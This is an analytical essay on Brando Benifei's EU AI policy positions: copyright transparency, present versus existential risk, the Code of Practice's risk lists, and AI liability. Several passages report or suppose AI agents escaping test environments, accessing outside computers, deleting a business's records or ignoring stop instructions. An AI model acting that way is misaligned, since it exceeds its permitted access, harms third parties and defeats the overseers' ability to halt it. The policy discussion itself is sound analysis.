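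Voss's draft demanded an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. Benifei and his colleagues replaced this with transparency "to the maximum extent technologically feasible". They wanted rightsholders to be able to find out whether a developer had used their content, where and when the developer had collected it, and on what legal basis. Developers would still need to keep far better records than the template requires, but they would not have to identify every protected work on the internet.

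Benifei's group also softened the penalty for secrecy. Voss wanted an irrebuttable presumption, under which the law would treat a provider that failed to meet its transparency duties as having trained on the protected works in question, even if it could prove otherwise. Benifei's group preferred a rebuttable presumption, which would let the provider defend itself with its own records. This is fairer because it puts the burden of proof on the only party that has the evidence, without making a company liable for copying that never happened. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) counts even a rebuttable presumption among the major barriers to data access. Biga prefers the present opt-out with clearer, standardised notices, and points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces.

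Benifei was more cautious than Voss about payment. He co-signed the deletion of a demand that the Commission immediately oblige AI providers to pay for protected content. The group instead proposed voluntary collective licences for each sector, such as music or news, with a trusted third party setting the rates as a last resort if one side refused to negotiate in good faith. But the amendment on the presumption would also have applied it to providers that declined these licences. They would have had to prove their compliance with copyright law, so they would not have been entirely free to decline.

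The group also wanted registers of opted-out works that developers could check before training. This would ease the problem in Parliament's 2023 clause, because rightsholders would identify the protected works themselves. The technology industry is wary of such plans. In *Copyright & AI*, written for an industry-backed project, Wham (2026) warned the Commission against mandating flawed opt-out mechanisms and called for international standards.

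All of this assumes that the mining exception covers AI training, which Voss denied in his draft. Wölken and four colleagues tabled an amendment stating that it does. Benifei did not sign that amendment, but he signed the proposal for registers of works opted out under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to AI training. Szpunar has since lent support to this reading by finding that the exception would not unreasonably prejudice rightsholders.

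Parliament moved towards the Socialists and Democrats' position. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for wider access to knowledge, reports in *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026) that the legal affairs committee recognised in January 2026 that the exception covers training. The committee also limited the presumption and dropped the immediate payment duty. The full Parliament adopted the report on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* (2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission, and Parliament's summary of it includes voluntary collective licences by sector.

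The Commission has since consulted on copyright, aiming to improve creators' pay while making it easier for AI companies to use protected content. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), the think tank Open Future's response, argues that these aims conflict and that individual licensing cannot reconcile them, because deals happen mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. It proposes a collective payment tied to the training of AI models. The collective licences that Benifei supported would help smaller rightsholders bargain, but as long as they remain voluntary, they will not cover the many authors who never join.

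## Which risks of general-purpose AI did Benifei think the law should address?

Benifei thought the law should deal first with harms people already faced, such as discrimination, illegal content and threats to democracy. He ranked the danger of losing control of very capable AI lower, though he did not dismiss it. He spoke or signed statements on the subject four times between April and July 2023, and the weight he gave that danger varied.

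### Four statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Benifei and eleven other Members of the European Parliament responded on 17 April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They agreed with the letter's "core message", but interpreted it as a call for "significant political attention" to powerful AI, which is much less than a pause. They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements".

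Even so, the twelve warned that inaction could widen the gap between AI's development and "our ability to steer it", and they asked laboratories to "maintain control over the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building". They promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act and called on Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on very powerful AI. They asked democratic countries to think about how to govern its development, and invited other countries, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint.

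In the plenary debate on 13 June, by contrast, Benifei said that alarms about AI, including one about the extinction of humanity by "sentient algorithms", often came from the big technology companies themselves. Speaking in Italian, he said that Europe had worked on a response to risks that already exist, "non quelli futuribili" (not the hypothetical future ones), according to the European Parliament's transcript. He presented the chapter on systems like ChatGPT as a way to obtain transparency and reduce the risks of discrimination and illegal content. He also mentioned the environmental cost of training large models. He spent longer on facial recognition in public spaces, where he considered the benefits unproven but the risks of abuse and error proven, especially for women, children and people who are not white.

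The next day, after the vote, his political group, the S&D, published a press release titled *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Benifei called ChatGPT a "wake-up call" and said Europe was ready to respond to "existing – and also future – risks".

Three weeks later a Fortune journalist asked Benifei whether he shared the fear of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI posed a risk of extinction. "The existential risks that Sam Altman speaks about are there," he replied, adding that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them. Pressed further, he said that "reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*, also report that the harms he wanted the law to address included mass surveillance with biometric cameras,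 predictive policing, deepfakes that defame citizens or politicians, and discrimination by hiring software.

### One position or several

Taken literally, Benifei's June speech contradicts the press release, because he said on Tuesday that the law was not about future risks and on Wednesday that it was. The statements conflict less if he meant different things by the two phrases. He had just mentioned sentient algorithms in the speech, and *futuribili* suggests things that might happen one day. By "future" risks in the press release, he could have meant the more ordinary problems of chatbots in the next few years.

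On this reading, Benifei consistently held that present harms came first and that the same duties would also cover later dangers. Article 28b partly supports this reading, because it required developers to look for reasonably foreseeable risks to safety as well as to fundamental rights, and to make their models corrigible. A developer could have used the same procedures to test for biased answers and for resistance to shutdown.

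Alternatively, he may have adjusted his emphasis to suit his audience. The April letter addressed two presidents and the AI laboratories at a time of public alarm. In June he was asking colleagues for a negotiating mandate, so it helped to present the Act as a practical law rather than a response to science fiction. In July he told a business magazine that his main message was about freedom, productivity and opportunity.

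The first reading is more convincing about his priorities, and the second about his tone. In all three statements he made in his own name, Benifei put present harms first, and only his acknowledgement of future harms varied. The April letter puts much more emphasis on controlling powerful AI, but it is weak evidence of his own view. Its signatories came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR, and any of them could have asked for that passage.

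### What a law about present harms could miss

A serious objection to Benifei's order of priorities is that lawmakers who start from known harms will require companies to test for those harms, while a more capable model may be dangerous in ways that nobody had to test. For example, a model with a new ability to work for hours without supervision could pass every check for discrimination and still ignore an instruction to stop.

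This problem is worse because companies had to meet Article 28b's duties before putting a model on the EU market, but a dangerous model could cause harm earlier, while its developer was still testing it. In 2026 several developers reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gained access to outside organisations' computers during tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told her that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

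The best reply is that the final Act does not depend on a fixed list of harms. Its duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents apply whatever the cause. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argued at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the Act was sufficient for autonomous agents. The Commission has also started to use its powers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

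Benifei's own reply in 2023, that talk of extinction distracts from the problems consumers face, is weaker. It is fair as a criticism of public debate, where attention is limited, and of companies that warn of distant catastrophes while resisting rules on their current products. But a law can require tests for both kinds of danger, and only a few companies build models capable enough to need testing for catastrophic ones. The flexible duties in the final Act are a better answer to the objection, provided that companies look for the right risks, which the Code of Practice had to settle in 2025.

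### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the method for assessing and mitigating systemic risks to codes of practice. The AI Office organised the drafting of the first one. Independent experts chaired four working groups, and there were almost a thousand participants, including companies, civil society groups, national representatives and observers. Since companies could show compliance by following the Code, a risk missing from it might get little attention in practice.

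The third draft, published in March 2025, divided systemic risks into two lists. Signatories would always have to assess four of them:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of control over the model

The second list contained risks that providers could choose to consider, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Earlier drafts had required signatories to assess large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to this optional list.

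This almost reversed the order Benifei had set out in 2023. Assessing the risk of loss of control was now compulsory, while assessing the risk of discrimination, which he had named in his plenary speech, was optional. He and other members who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen expressing "grave concern". ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their complaint that the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They said the trilogue negotiators had never intended this, and called it dangerous and undemocratic to narrow a law through a code of practice.

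The members also warned that the provider of a very widely used model might adopt more extreme political positions, make foreign interference or election manipulation easier, contribute to discrimination, restrict access to information or spread illegal content. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not protect society from systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. They wanted these risks treated as equally binding with loss of control, which they did not ask her to drop from the compulsory list.

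The Act mostly supported their position. Its definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and one of its recitals mentions discrimination and disinformation alongside models that copy themselves or escape human control. The Code's drafters had one good argument, that the same definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one, and the Act already regulates hiring tools as high-risk.

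That argument works better for hiring than for democracy. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot and unintentionally makes it favour one party when users ask about an election. The high-risk rules on influencing elections would probably not apply, because a general chatbot is not intended for that purpose. The bias might not count as manipulation either, since nobody planned it. Yet it would affect millions of conversations at once, and only the developer could reliably measure and remove it. The scale of this present-day harm depends on how capable and popular the model is, so a code on systemic risk is a sensible place to address it.

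The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. It kept the same four compulsory risks, so the members did not get discrimination or democracy added. But signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. If they find that their model poses such a risk on a systemic scale, they must assess and mitigate it like the four compulsory ones.

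This was a partial success for Benifei and his colleagues. A company can no longer ignore fundamental rights altogether, as the March draft would have allowed. But the company makes the first judgement on whether a risk is systemic, so one that doesn't want to examine its chatbot's political bias has an incentive to judge the bias too small to qualify.

Benifei responded jointly with Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI with him. They welcomed the Code as a "compromise" and a necessary first layer of protection, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, but worried about how it would work in practice. At the time, it was uncertain whether the largest providers would sign.

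Three civil society organisations, two members of Parliament and several researchers later raised a similar concern in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for instance about safety test results. This matters particularly for fundamental rights, because the Code leaves much of the initial judgement to the company.

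### Liability after the incidents of 2026

By autumn 2026 Benifei was concentrating on what happens to people after an AI system harms them. In an October interview with Jahangir, he argued that the AI Act is no substitute for civil liability, because fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. He also said that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes decisions autonomously, as Soares (2026) summarises in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

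The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to deal with these problems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the burden of proof for claimants, let courts request evidence from AI providers and created a presumption, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the damage. Benifei was his group's shadow rapporteur on the proposal.

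Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and deletes a wholesaler's order records. The Commission could fine the developer, but the wholesaler would receive none of the money. To win damages under ordinary national rules, the wholesaler would usually have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the deletion. The evidence would be in the developer's logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software but compensates only individuals, so it would not help the wholesaler.

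A revived directive could help, but not if the Commission reintroduced the old text unchanged. The 2022 proposal let courts request evidence only about high-risk systems, and an agent under test might not be one. In 2025 Benifei and Axel Voss wrote to the Commission proposing an updated version in its next package of digital legislation (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak now wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

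In the plenary debate of 22 October 2026, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, accused the Socialists and Greens of "screaming for more regulation" and said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. This does not address Benifei's point, because the Act does not give victims a general right to damages.

The Commission's practical argument is harder to dismiss. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, said there had been "a big reluctance" among national governments and no prospect of an early agreement. Parliament has also been divided, and three of its groups, including the EPP and the liberals, rejected the proposal in an internal market committee opinion in February 2025 (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). In December, two months after the proposal was formally withdrawn, an overwhelming majority of the legal affairs committee declined to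 challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributes this partly to progressive members who did not want to weaken their case in another lawsuit.

Benifei's argument predates the incidents, though they have made it more urgent. He criticised the withdrawal in February 2025, and he and Voss sent their letter long before the incidents involving the agents. His other statements do not suggest that loss of control has become his main concern. In June 2026 he was still warning about deepfakes, disinformation and the risks to democracy, according to Italpress' *IA, Benifei "Rischi per democrazia, serve app Ue per partecipazione cittadini"* (2026).

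His emphasis has shifted a little, from treating autonomous AI mostly as a distraction in 2023 to using it in 2026 as an example of why victims need better rules of evidence. Some of his former co-negotiators have gone further. Voss has criticised companies for doing too little to avoid losing control of their models, and in the October debate he proposed international inspections and mandatory testing before release. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who also signed the April 2023 letter, called for an "AI restraint treaty" modelled on arms control.
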